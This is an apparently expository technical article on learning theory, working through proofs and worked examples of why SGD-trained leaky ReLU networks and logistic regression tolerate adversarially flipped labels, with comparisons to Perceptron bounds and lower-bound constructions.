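The theorem explains why width alone need not be harmful, since a network with a million hidden units has the same error bound as one with ten. The bound goes to zero as the share of wrong labels does. The theorem does not explain why networks tolerate the much higher noise rates in experiments, where 10% or more of the labels may be wrong. More data would not bring the bound down to OPT, because it stays a multiple of OPT however long the training runs. Under random noise, however, the algorithms of the previous section get as close to OPT as the user likes.

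### Some step before T

The guarantee holds for at least one network produced during training, but not necessarily the last. The right step depends on the unknown distribution, so the theorem does not specify when to stop training. For the linear classifier in the 2020 paper, the bound applies to the final weights.

The obvious remedy is to test the network on held-out examples during training and keep the best version. In their experiments, Frei, Cao and Gu used 10,000 held-out examples and checked every 100 steps. These examples do not need clean labels, because the theorem concerns the error on corrupted labels.

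But the proof supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem states, because it bounds the sum, and therefore the average, of a smoothed error over all T steps. A user without held-out data can pick one step at random and get the same bound in expectation, after a number of steps of the same order. If training continues on fresh examples, the factor 4/α in this average bound falls towards 2/α, which would reduce the 4.9 above to about 2.4. Most networks in the run are therefore about as good as the one the theorem guarantees, although the last one could still be bad.

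### One pass through the data

Online SGD uses each example only once, so the network cannot memorise a flipped label by repetition. Each step uses a fresh draw from the corrupted distribution, so on average it lowers the loss on that whole distribution rather than on a fixed training set. The usual worry about overfitting is mostly about the difference between these two losses.

The number of examples further weakens the connection with overfitting, because networks of ordinary size are not overparameterised where the bound is informative. At OPT = 0.0007 in the margin example, with η = 0.1 and G = 1, the constants in the proof put T at about 100 million. By the width theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues, about 200 million hidden units are enough to fit any labelling of almost any set of that many points in the plane. The 2021 theorem covers a network of that size, but a network with a thousand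 hidden units has only 2,000 trainable weights in the plane, too few to memorise the sample.

*Proxy Convexity* (Frei and Gu, 2021) partly removes the restriction to one pass by analysing full-batch gradient descent for a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU. At some step, the network's error rate on the training labels is at most of order √OPT/α, plus an ε that shrinks with longer training. The result bounds only the training error, and a low training error is no evidence that a network that can fit every label does well on new inputs.

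### When the leak goes to zero

The bound grows like 1/α and becomes infinite for the plain ReLU, max(0, z), which is more common in practice. This is partly because a plain ReLU unit has slope zero wherever its weighted sum is negative, so an example on that side doesn't change the unit's weights.

Brutzkus and colleagues show that this can halt training even when every label is correct. In their example, the inputs are the d coordinate vectors, all labelled +1, and half of the hidden units have positive outer weights. If every unit with a positive outer weight starts inactive on some input, SGD with the hinge loss never learns that input. In 1,000 dimensions, a network with 14 hidden units gets stuck with probability at least 99%, while one with 36 succeeds with probability at least 99%. They also prove that for plain ReLU networks of any width, the loss on every linearly separable sample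 has a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but where the loss is above one half. So no guarantee for plain ReLU can hold for every width and every starting point, as the leaky ReLU theorem does.

### An adversary who sees the sample

In the theorem, the adversary fixes the flip probabilities before the examples are drawn. A stronger adversary would see the training set before choosing which labels to flip. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a simple change to the training procedure removes this advantage. The user collects a much larger sample, lets the adversary corrupt it, and trains on a random subset. Seeing the full sample helps the adversary little because it doesn't know which examples will end up in the subset.

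The result applies to any learning algorithm, including online SGD. If the algorithm needs n examples, the larger sample must have on the order of n⁴/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted change in the algorithm's probability of success. When the adversary can only flip binary labels, this sample size does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For the 2021 theorem, however, the result holds only in principle, because with n at 100 million, n⁴ is 10³². Success must also be measured on clean labels, since there is no longer a fixed corrupted distribution to test on.

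### Earlier guarantees for noisy labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, assume that the inputs have length one and fall into K tight clusters, each with a single true label. An adversary may change a limited share of the labels in every cluster. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the limit is a quarter. They prove that a sufficiently wide network with a smooth activation function, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, reaches a point where it assigns the true label to every input near a cluster centre. This takes at most on the order of K steps, up to factors that depend on how distinct the cluster centres are.

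Frei, Cao and Gu object that this work gives no bound on the error on new data. Li and colleagues say that they do not address generalisation in the traditional sense, but their theorem covers every point near a cluster centre, whether or not it was in the training set, and they suggest treating this region as the test data. If new inputs come from the same clusters, the clean test error is zero, which is far better than anything the 2021 theorem guarantees. However, this result requires a much weaker adversary. Correct labels must outnumber wrong ones within each cluster, whereas the adversary of Frei, Cao and Gu could use all its allowed flips to change every label in one cluster.

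Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, studied random flips at any rate p below one half. They changed the training in two alternative ways:

1. Add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current weights and their starting values.
2. Give each training example its own extra adjustable number, which is added to the network's output during training and thrown away afterwards. The extra number can absorb a wrong label, so the network doesn't have to.

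The analysis applies to extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training. The output then depends almost linearly on the change in the weights, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are in these features. For such networks, both methods lead to the same solution, kernel ridge regression. Without either method, the network would fit every noisy label exactly.

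Hu and colleagues bound the error on clean labels. If the true labels fit the kernel well enough and the penalty grows slowly with the sample size, the error goes to zero as the number of examples increases, even with 40% of the labels flipped. Part of the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 at 10% noise and 5 at 40%. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels wrong, the second method reached 88.9% test accuracy at the end of training, while ordinary training reached 85.9% at its best point. The network, a 34-layer ResNet, was probably too narrow for the theory to apply.

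| | Li and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Frei, Cao and Gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | adversarial, at most a quarter of each cluster (two classes) | random, any rate below one half | adversarial, only the average limited |
| Inputs | tight clusters | any for which the true labels suit the kernel | sub-exponential |
| Width | large, depending on the clusters | extremely large | any |
| Training | full-batch, stopped early | full-batch with a penalty or extra variables | one pass of SGD |
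| Guarantee | true label near every cluster centre | clean error goes to zero with more data | corrupted error Õ(OPT/γ) or Õ(√OPT) |

None of the three results implies another. The 2021 theorem restricts the adversary and the choice of network far less than the other two do, but it guarantees the least accuracy.

### How much regularisation is left?

Frei, Cao and Gu's theorem shows that the network generalises despite adversarial noise, even though their training procedure has no weight decay, dropout or other penalty. They infer that explicit regularisation cannot fully explain this and that implicit regularisation by SGD plays an important part. They add that the neural tangent kernel can't explain it either, because that theory depends on a particular width, starting point and learning rate, while their theorem allows any width and any starting point.

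Hu and colleagues use the word "regularisation" more broadly. They consider some form of it necessary when labels are wrong, and they count early stopping as one. By that definition, Frei, Cao and Gu relied on regularisation in their experiments, because they chose the best step with held-out data. This objection applies less to their theorem, because a randomly chosen step satisfies the same bound and the bound does not worsen if training continues on new examples.

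The restriction to one pass is a more serious limitation. It prevents the repeated updates through which networks come to fit wrong labels, but it requires an enormous supply of fresh data. The claim of "no explicit regularisation" is literally correct, because the restriction is not a penalty. However, the theorem shows only that SGD on fresh examples does not need a penalty to stay within a certain factor of the best halfspace's error. The theorem does not cover the case that concerned Hu and colleagues, in which a network trains to convergence on a fixed set of examples and can return to each wrong label until it fits.

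## Why does SGD keep learning the true rule despite the flipped labels?

The proof of the 2021 theorem extends Novikoff's 1962 argument about the Perceptron, an early algorithm that learns a halfspace from one example at a time. Novikoff's argument compares the length of the weight vector with its component in the direction of the true rule. The component grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, but the length grows only like the square root of that number. Since the component cannot exceed the length, the Perceptron must eventually stop making mistakes.

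### The Perceptron argument

The Perceptron keeps a weight vector w, which starts at zero, and predicts sign(w·x). It changes w only after a mistake, when it replaces w with w + yx.

Suppose every input has length at most 1, and some vector v of length one satisfies y(v·x) ≥ γ on every example. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short version of the proof. After M mistakes:

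1. v·w is at least γM, because each mistake adds y(v·x), which is at least γ.
2. The squared length of w is at most M. Each mistake changes it by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The term 2y(w·x) is at most zero because w misclassified x, and |x|² is at most 1.
3. v·w is at most the length of w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So γM ≤ √M, which means M ≤ 1/γ².

With γ = 0.5, the Perceptron makes at most four mistakes, in any dimension and on any number of examples.

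### From one weight vector to a network

Brutzkus and colleagues extended this argument to leaky ReLU networks, for data with a margin γ and no wrong labels. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once y f(x) reaches 1. SGD therefore updates the weights only on examples the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

Let W be the matrix with rows w_1, …, w_m. To measure progress, the proof needs a matrix of the same shape that represents the true rule. Let V have the rows

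v_j = sign(a_j) · v/√m.

A network with weights V predicts sign(v·x), as the halfspace v does. The squares of V's entries sum to 1 at any network width. The inner product ⟨W, V⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, replaces v·w.

Each update adds η · y · ∇f(x) to W, where row j of ∇f(x) is a_j σ′(w_j·x) x. Because a_j v_j = v/m for every j,

y⟨∇f(x), V⟩ = s(x) · y(v·x),

where s(x) is the average slope of the m hidden units at x. The width has dropped out, since a sum of m terms, each with weight 1/m, is an average. The average slope is at least α, so every update raises ⟨W, V⟩ by at least ηαγ.

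The length of W grows slowly because of the identity zσ′(z) = σ(z), known as *homogeneity*. It gives

⟨W, ∇f(x)⟩ = Σ a_j σ′(w_j·x)(w_j·x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x) = f(x).

An update therefore changes the squared length of W by 2η · y f(x) + η²‖∇f(x)‖². SGD makes the update only if y f(x) < 1, and ‖∇f(x)‖² is at most |x|², again at any width. The increase is at most 2η + η². Starting from zero weights, M updates must satisfy ηαγM ≤ √((2η + η²)M), and so

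M ≤ (1 + 2/η) / (α²γ²).

For η = 1 and α = γ = 0.5, SGD makes at most 48 updates, however many hidden units the network has. For α = 1 and a very large η, the bound becomes the Perceptron's 1/γ². Brutzkus and colleagues also construct data on which SGD needs on the order of 1/γ² + 1/(γη) updates, so the bound cannot be improved by much.

The limit counts updates over all passes through the data, so SGD eventually fits every training example and stops. The limit also bounds the test error through a compression argument. The final weights depend only on the starting weights and the few examples that caused updates, so the other examples act as a test set on which the network makes no mistakes. With probability 1 − δ, the test error is at most about 8M · log(n/δ)/n. For M = 48, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, that is about 6%.

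Brutzkus and colleagues checked this on 4,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, chosen so that a halfspace separates the two digits. They trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, 40 times each, on 3,000 of the images. All three sizes fitted the training set and did well on the remaining 1,000 images, even though the two larger networks were overparameterised.

### What a flipped label breaks

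The proof needs y(v·x) ≥ γ on every example. On a flipped example y(v·x) is negative, and the update moves W away from V.

The compression argument fails too. If 1.7% of 100,000 labels are wrong, the bound on the test error is above 2 even if each wrong label causes just one update. Frei and colleagues point out that the strategy of Brutzkus and colleagues needs a halfspace with zero error and zero hinge loss, which no longer exists once labels are flipped. Frei and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best halfspace instead of counting updates until training stops.

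For the Perceptron, such a comparison takes only a small change to the proof. Let v now be the best halfspace, and give each example the cost max(0, 1 − y(v·x)/γ), which is v's hinge loss measured in units of γ. A mistake on an example raises v·w by at least γ · (1 − cost). If L is the total cost of the examples on which the Perceptron errs, then γ(M − L) ≤ √M, or

M ≤ L + √M/γ.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove this bound and several variants. The loss is zero for an example that v classifies correctly with a margin of at least γ, and 1 + |v·x|/γ for a flipped example. The number of mistakes now grows with the number of examples, but over a long run the mistake rate is at most the average loss.

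For a single linear classifier trained by gradient descent, a different proof uses convexity. A convex loss has no bad local minima, so gradient descent ends with a loss not much higher than that of any fixed classifier, such as a large multiple of v. In their 2020 paper, Frei and colleagues bounded the fixed classifier's loss by splitting the data into flipped points, points near the boundary and well-classified points. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so for the 2021 theorem they kept this split but used the Perceptron argument instead of convexity.

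### The gradient factor as a loss

The logistic loss ℓ never reaches zero, so every example causes an update. The update is scaled by g = −ℓ′(y f(x)) = 1/(1 + e^(y f(x))), the negative of the loss's slope. This factor is also a loss, because it is positive and falls as y f(x) rises.

If the network misclassifies an example, then y f(x) ≤ 0 and g is at least −ℓ′(0) = 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the error rate is therefore at most twice the average of g. Let the *surrogate risk* R_t be the expected value of g on a new example for the network at step t. Bounding R_t then bounds the error on corrupted labels.

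The proof tracks R_t because it also measures how much the network is still learning. When R_t is high, many examples have a large g and cause large updates.

### Progress towards the best halfspace

Build V from the best halfspace v, and let H_t be the expected value of ⟨W, V⟩ at step t. One SGD step adds ηg · y∇f(x) to W, so it changes ⟨W, V⟩ by

ηg · s(x) · y(v·x).

There are three cases:

| Example | y(v·x) | s(x) · y(v·x) is at least | Cost c(x, y) |
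|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, at least γ from the boundary | γ or more | αγ | 0 |
| Correct label, within γ of the boundary | between 0 and γ | 0 | 1 |
| Flipped label | negative | −\|v·x\| | 1 + \|v·x\|/γ |

"Flipped" here means that v disagrees with the label, which is true of a share OPT of the examples. A single inequality covers all three rows:

s(x) · y(v·x) ≥ γ · (α − c(x, y)).

Multiply both sides by ηg. Since g is at most 1, the cost term is at most ηγ · c(x, y). Taking the average over a new example gives

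H_{t+1} ≥ H_t + ηγ · (αR_t − ξ),

where ξ is the average cost. It depends on the data, the noise and the choice of γ, but not on the network or the step. This step relies on the restriction to one pass, because the average of g equals R_t only if each example is new.

The inequality shows why learning continues despite the flipped labels. When the weights start at zero, g = 0.5 for every example. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, the margin γ and α are both 0.5, and 1.7% of the labels are flipped. In the first step, the correct labels raise H by at least 0.12η on average, and the flipped ones lower it by at most 0.008η, about one-fifteenth as much.

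As the network learns, g shrinks on correctly labelled examples and approaches 1 on flipped ones, so the ratio falls. But even if g were 1 on every flipped example, the correct labels would outweigh the flipped ones until the average g on correctly labelled examples dropped to about 0.07. By then the network misclassifies at most about 14% of those examples, so the flipped labels can halt progress only after it has learned most of the rule.

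### The length of the weights

Rising alignment alone is not enough, because H could grow without limit if the weights simply got longer. Let G_t be the square root of the expected squared length of W at step t. The starting length is G_0. By homogeneity, one step changes the squared length by

2ηg · y f(x) + η²g²‖∇f(x)‖².

Write z for y f(x). The middle factor is then z/(1 + e^z), which is negative when the network misclassifies the example and never exceeds 1. The squared gradient is at most |x|², and the theorem's limit on the learning rate keeps η²|x|² at or below η on average. The squared length therefore grows by at most 3η per step, and

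G_T ≤ G_0 + √(3ηT).

Updates on flipped examples often reduce the norm of the weights. For example, if the network contradicts a flipped label with y f(x) = −3, the middle term is about −5.7η and the gradient term adds less than η when η|x|² ≤ 1, so the norm falls.

### The contradiction

Suppose R_t stays above 2ξ/α throughout the first T steps. Then αR_t − ξ is always above ξ, and H grows by more than ηγξ at every step. H cannot exceed G, because V has length 1. Rounding √3 up to 2, as Frei and colleagues do, gives

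ηγξT ≤ 2G_0 + 2√(ηT).

The left side grows like T and the right side like √T, so the inequality must fail once T is large enough. R_t must have dropped to 2ξ/α or lower at some step before then. The network at that step has error at most 2R_t, which is at most 4ξ/α.

Take inputs of length at most 1, zero starting weights, η = 1, γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.05. If no correctly labelled point lies inside the margin, flipped points cost at most 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 each, so ξ = 0.05 allows an OPT of about 0.017. If the surrogate risk stayed above 2ξ/α = 0.2, the two quantities would have to satisfy:

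| Steps T | H is at least | G is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 80 |
| 6,400 | 160 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 200 |

The assumption cannot hold beyond 6,400 steps, so by then SGD must have produced a network with surrogate risk at most 0.2, and therefore error at most 0.4.

Starting the weights at zero keeps the arithmetic simple, but all hidden units with the same outer weight then receive identical updates, so the network behaves like one with two hidden units no matter how wide it is. Other starting weights avoid this but raise the limit on the number of steps, to about 6,600 with G_0 = 1 and about 42,000 with G_0 = 316, the earlier example of a large initialisation.

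The argument shows that W cannot keep making progress towards V at a constant rate, as it would if the risk stayed high, but it does not show that W ends up pointing in the direction of V.

The general theorem also needs a bound on ξ when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Points inside the margin contribute at most φ(γ), and the constant term for flipped points contributes OPT. The rest is 1/γ times the average of |v·x| over flipped points, counting all other points as zero. Under the tail assumption, the probability that a point is flipped and lies further than t from the boundary is at most the smaller of OPT and e^(−t/C). Integrating this bound over all t shows that the average is at most C · (1 + log(1/OPT)) · OPT. Multiplying the total bound on ξ by 4/α gives the bound in the theorem.

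The preprint by Frei and colleagues contains three slips. It compares g with 0 instead of 1/2 in the Markov step, wrongly puts a minus sign before the squared gradient, and in one place misstates the harm from a flipped label as (1 + 1/γ)|v·x|. The theorem holds once these are corrected.

The preprint's final inequality also has an unnecessary factor α on the left, which inflates the number of steps by a factor of up to 1/α². In the earlier example with α = 0.1 and OPT = 0.0007, removing it reduces the 100 million steps to about one million. About two million hidden units, rather than 200 million, would then be enough to memorise the sample.

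### Which parts need the leaky ReLU

The inequality for H holds for any increasing activation function whose slope stays between α and 1. The bound on G requires exact homogeneity, which smooth activation functions lack.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, relax this condition. They keep the lower bound on the slope but require only that σ(z) and zσ′(z) differ by at most a constant κ, which allows smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU. For full-batch gradient descent on linearly separable data with correct labels, they prove that the logistic loss, averaged over the run, goes to zero at any width, even when the learning rate is so large that the loss oscillates at first.

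Cai and colleagues use outer weights of ±1/m, which makes the bound on G independent of the width m. With ±1/√m, the units' discrepancies could add up to κ√m, and the bound would depend on the width.

For smooth activations, Frei and Gu do not need the bound on G. If the surrogate risk on the training set is well above the noise term, the average gradient has a substantial component along V, so the gradient cannot be small. But gradient descent on a smooth loss eventually reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the surrogate risk must be low there.

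### How much one flipped label can do

A flipped label has limited influence because g never exceeds 1. The update it causes has length at most η|x|, however confidently the network contradicts it. Other losses lack this cap. The slopes below show how strongly an example pulls on the weights:

| y f(x) | Logistic loss | Squared loss, (1 − y f(x))² | Exponential loss, e^(−y f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
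| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 8 | 20 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 22 | 22,026 |

With the exponential loss, a single flipped example at y f(x) = −10 would have as much weight in the gradient as 22,026 examples at f(x) = 0, so the step in the proof that replaces g by 1 on flipped examples would fail.

Even with the cap, the loss on a flipped point grows with |x|, so distant flips do the most harm. At γ = 0.5, a flipped point has a loss of 2 if it lies 0.5 from the boundary, 3 at distance 1 and 11 at distance 5. To add 0.05 to the average loss, an adversary must flip 2.5% of all labels if the flipped points lie at distance 0.5, but less than 0.5% if they lie at distance 5.

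Limiting how much each example can change the weights is not enough to guarantee a good classifier. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear models. *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, this has the same effect as replacing the loss with a straight line beyond some point. The new loss is still convex, so outliers can still dominate it.

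Menon and colleagues prove that when only the slope of the loss is clipped, for any threshold there is a linearly separable distribution on which random label flips make the linear classifier that minimizes the clipped loss no better than guessing. This is consistent with the guarantees of Frei and colleagues, because those guarantees become uninformative when the margin is small compared with the noise rate.

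Menon and colleagues' remedy is to clip only the logarithm inside the logistic loss and leave the sigmoid, which turns the output into a probability, unchanged. The resulting loss levels off, so examples whose labels the classifier very confidently contradicts barely change the weights. The non-convex loss of Diakonikolas and colleagues has the same effect.

### Where the bound loses accuracy

In the worked example, the best halfspace gets 1.7% of the labels wrong, while the guarantee allows 40%. Several steps of the proof contribute to this difference.

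The factor of two that longer training recovers comes from the condition R_t > 2ξ/α. Adding up the inequality for H over all steps bounds the average surrogate risk by

(1/α) · [ ξ + 2G_0/(ηγT) + 2/(γ√(ηT)) ].

In the example this is 0.2 after 6,400 steps and 0.11 after 640,000, so the bound on the average error falls from 40% to 22%.

The Markov step can loosen the bound by another factor of two. It is exact only if g is 1/2 on every misclassified example and zero on every other one. When a network confidently predicts the opposite of the flipped labels, g is near 1 on those examples, so the bound counts each of these errors almost twice.

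The factor 1/α comes from assuming the worst slope for each kind of example, α for correct labels and 1 for flipped ones. The factor would disappear if the average slope s(x) were the same at every point. But training might leave most units in their steep part exactly at the examples with flipped labels, so the proof has to cover that case.

Some of the loss is easy to avoid. The proof charges flipped examples for their full cost and then counts them again in R_t. Treating the two kinds of example separately in the inequality for H, and applying the Markov step only to correct labels, bounds the average error in the long run by

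OPT · (1 + 2/(αγ))

for data with a margin and inputs of length at most 1. In the example this is 15%, compared with the 20% that the formula above approaches as T grows.

The Perceptron has a much better guarantee on the same data. With an average cost of 0.05 and 6,400 examples, it makes at most about 358 mistakes in expectation, by the bound of Mohri and Rostamizadeh. Since each example is new when the Perceptron predicts its label, its successive classifiers have an average error of at most 5.6%. Most of the gap between 1.7% and 40% therefore comes from extending the argument to a network with the logistic loss, and only a small part comes from the flipped labels.

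## Can the square-root error bound be improved?

The error bound for Gaussian-like data has two terms, about γ from points inside the margin and about OPT/γ from flipped labels. Choosing γ = √OPT minimizes their sum and gives the √OPT bound. At OPT = 0.01, the sum is 0.20 for γ = √OPT = 0.1, compared with 0.52 for γ = 0.5 and 1.01 for γ = 0.01.

The exponent depends on how quickly the data thin out near the boundary. If the share of points within γ of the boundary shrinks like γ^p, the same balancing gives an error bound of order OPT^(p/(1+p)). This is the square root of OPT for p = 1 and OPT^(2/3) for p = 2, and it approaches OPT as p grows and the soft margin becomes a gap. The trade-off could be an artefact of the proof, because an adversary might not be able to cause this much error. Researchers have settled this question for a single linear classifier, the simplest related model.

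### The same rate for logistic regression

Logistic regression trains one weight vector w with the logistic loss ℓ and predicts sign(w·x). Frei and colleagues derived its √OPT bound in 2020 by bounding the loss of a good reference classifier. Take the best halfspace v, stretched to length V, and suppose every input has length at most 1. Then

loss of Vv ≤ (1 + V) · OPT + φ(γ) + ℓ(Vγ).

A flipped point has loss at most 1 + V, a correct point inside the margin has loss less than 1, and any other correct point has loss at most ℓ(Vγ). Lengthening v lowers the last bound but raises the first. With V near log(1/OPT)/γ, the last bound is about OPT and the flipped points contribute about OPT · log(1/OPT)/γ to the loss. The network theorem has the same trade-off.

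Gradient descent nearly matches the loss of this reference classifier, and the error rate is at most the loss divided by ℓ(0) = 0.69. For a margin of 0.5 and OPT = 0.01, the best V is about 8, which gives a loss of at most 0.11 and an error of at most 16%. Unlike the network theorem, this result allows full-batch training that reuses its examples. Getting within ε of the √OPT bound takes on the order of 1/(OPT · ε²) examples, ignoring logarithms.

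Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss removes the logarithm from the bound, because the hinge loss reaches zero at a finite margin.

### What every convex loss gives up

Without any condition on the inputs, minimising a convex loss can fail almost completely. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example on a line. A share 1 − OPT of the points is split evenly between +M and −M with correct labels, and the rest are at +1 and −1 with flipped labels. At w = 0, each point contributes to the gradient in proportion to its distance from the origin. For OPT = 0.01 and M = 0.01, the total contribution is proportional to 0.0099 for the correct points and 0.01 for the flipped ones, which push w in the opposite direction. Minimising the loss therefore makes w negative, and the classifier gets 99% of the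 labels wrong.

This requires a margin about as small as the noise rate. For data with a larger margin γ and inputs of length at most 1, Ben-David and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the hinge loss has error at most (1/γ + 1) · OPT. They also prove that no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of two, as long as the guarantee is below one half. With γ = 0.5 and OPT = 0.01, the hinge loss minimiser has error at most 3%, and every convex loss has some distribution on which its minimiser has error at least 1.5%. So for a linear classifier with a convex loss, only the constants and logarithms in the OPT/γ rate can be improved.

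The question is harder to settle for data without a gap. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that on Gaussian inputs an adversary can force an error of order OPT · √log(1/OPT) on the minimiser of any convex loss. The adversary flips labels only among the most distant points, in a pattern skewed relative to the true boundary, and the same flips work against every convex loss. In two dimensions, a share OPT of Gaussian points lies farther than √(2 log(1/OPT)) from the centre, which is about 3 at OPT = 0.01. The flipped points therefore contribute a gradient of order OPT · √log(1/OPT), and the boundary tilts until the gradient from the correctly labelled points cancels it.

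Heavier tails put those points farther out, which raises the error an adversary can force. It rises to OPT · log(1/OPT) for some log-concave inputs, and to OPT^(1−1/s) for inputs whose tails shrink only like the power −s of the distance. For light tails, this left a large gap between the error an adversary could provably force and the √OPT guarantee. At OPT = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the forced error is about 0.0009 for those log-concave inputs, and the guarantee is 0.01.

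### A distribution that costs a square root

Ji and colleagues closed the gap for the logistic loss with a distribution in the plane on which the minimiser really does have error of order √OPT. The true label is the sign of x₁, so the true boundary is the vertical axis. At OPT = 0.01 the distribution has these parts:

| Part | Location | Labels | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant squares | side 0.07, centred at (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | flipped | 1% |
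| Strips | 0.1 wide and 1 long, along the upper half of the boundary on its right and the lower half on its left | correct | 20% |
| Side squares | side 0.18, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | correct | 6.6% |
| Disc | spread evenly over the disc of radius 1 | correct | 72.4% |

The side squares are there only to make the variance equal in every direction. The distribution also has a bounded density and lies within distance 2 of the origin, so after rescaling it meets the conditions of both √OPT theorems.

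The distant squares do harm mainly by keeping w short. If all labels were correct, lengthening w in the true direction would always lower the loss. With the flips, a weight vector of length r has a loss of about 0.7 · r · OPT on the distant squares and a loss of order 1/r on correctly labeled points near the boundary. The sum is smallest when r is of order 1/√OPT. At OPT = 0.01, the best length is about 14.

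At that length, the classifier still has low confidence on correctly labelled points within 0.1 of the boundary, so they keep pulling on w. The strips contain many such points, but only at the upper right and lower left. Points at the upper right with label +1 pull w upwards, as do points at the lower left with label −1, so the boundary tilts away from the strips. The flipped squares pull in the same direction, but with a force of order OPT, compared with √OPT for the strips. Most of the tilt comes from correctly labelled points, which would have much less influence if the flips did not limit the length of w.

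For OPT up to 0.01, Ji and colleagues prove that the tilt is at least √OPT/30 radians and the error at least √OPT/(60π), or about 0.0053 · √OPT. The error bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.00003. For larger OPT, it is weaker than the trivial bound that every halfspace has error at least OPT.

The constant is very conservative, however. Setting the gradient to zero and solving numerically gives much larger errors:

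| OPT | Proved lower bound | Approximate error of the minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

At OPT = 1% the boundary tilts by about 8 degrees, and the classifier makes four times as many mistakes as the best halfspace. At OPT = 0.01% it makes almost thirty times as many. Minimising the logistic loss thus leads to error that scales as the square root of OPT at ordinary noise rates, although the proof alone establishes this only at tiny ones.

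### When logistic regression does better

The density of the data jumps at the edges of the strips. Ji and colleagues show that logistic regression reaches an error of Õ(OPT) if, in every two-dimensional projection of the data, the density changes smoothly around each circle centered at the origin.

To see why, compare the minimiser, which has length r and is tilted by an angle θ, with a vector of the same length in the true direction. Three things change:

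1. The tilted boundary misclassifies the clean points between the two boundaries. This costs at least a constant times rθ².
2. It may fit the flipped labels better. This gains at most a constant times rθ · OPT when the inputs are bounded.
3. It may have fewer points close to it. The logistic loss charges even correct points for being near the boundary, so a less crowded boundary has a lower loss.

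The minimiser cannot have a higher loss than the true direction, so the reductions in loss from tilting by an angle θ must at least offset the increase, which is of order rθ². With no smoothness condition, less crowding can reduce the loss by order 1/r, so θ can be of order 1/r, which is √OPT. With a smooth density, a small tilt changes the crowding only slightly and the reduction is at most of order θ/r, so θ is at most of order 1/r², which is OPT.

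A Gaussian is the same in every direction, so crowding plays no part. On Gaussian inputs, the worst error of logistic regression lies between OPT · √log(1/OPT) and OPT · log(1/OPT), up to constants. The √OPT bound that the soft-margin analysis gives for a Gaussian is therefore far from tight.

### Adding a Perceptron phase

For densities that are not smooth, Ji and colleagues get rid of the crowding term by changing the loss. The Perceptron loss max(0, −y(w·x)) is zero on every correctly classified point, however close to the boundary. But it is also zero at w = 0, so minimising it without restriction achieves nothing. Their method has two phases:

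1. Run logistic regression, and let v be the resulting direction, scaled to length one. Its angle to the true direction is of order √OPT, up to a logarithm.
2. Starting from v, run the Perceptron on fresh examples. After every update, project w back onto the region where w·v is at least 1.

The restriction keeps w from shrinking to zero, but it also excludes the unit vector in the true direction. To enter the region, that vector must be longer by about half the squared angle between v and the truth. Logistic regression guarantees an angle of about √OPT, so the extra length is about OPT/2. The Perceptron loss of the true direction comes only from flipped points and is of order OPT per unit of length, so the extra length adds about OPT² to the loss. A tilt of θ adds about θ², so an excess of OPT² permits a tilt of only about OPT, which improves on the √OPT from logistic regression. If v were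 off by a fixed angle instead, the excess would be of order OPT and the guarantee would fall back to √OPT.

The combined method reaches error O(OPT) + ε on bounded inputs, with an extra logarithm for sub-exponential ones. In the sub-exponential case it needs about d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε⁴ for the non-convex SGD of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It does not require guessing OPT. As in the network theorem, some step of the run is guaranteed to reach this error, but it may not be the last.

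### What carries over to networks

The network theorem of Frei and colleagues includes the linear case α = 1, where the output is u·x with u = Σ a_j w_j. Since the squares of the outer weights add up to 1, each SGD step changes u exactly as a step of logistic regression would, so the theorem at α = 1 is a theorem about logistic regression. No guarantee that covers α = 1 and assumes full minimisation of the logistic loss can improve on √OPT for all the distributions that the theorem allows. This is a deduction from a result that Ji and colleagues prove only for linear classifiers.

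The deduction can be extended to smaller α. For any α the output splits into two parts:

f(x) = (1 + α)/2 · u·x + (1 − α)/2 · Σ a_j |w_j·x|.

The second part of f, the sum of absolute values, is the same at x and −x. In the distribution of Ji and colleagues, a point x with label y is exactly as common as −x with label −y. The second part therefore adds to y f(x) at one of these points the same amount that it subtracts at the other. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss over the pair is lowest when the second part is zero. A network with outer weights of both signs can represent every linear function, so its lowest loss is that of logistic regression, with the same tilted boundary. Fully minimising the loss then gives an error of order √OPT at every α and every width, provided the network has outer weights of both signs. The same argument applies to the example of Ben-David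 and colleagues, where the best-fitting network gets nearly every label wrong.

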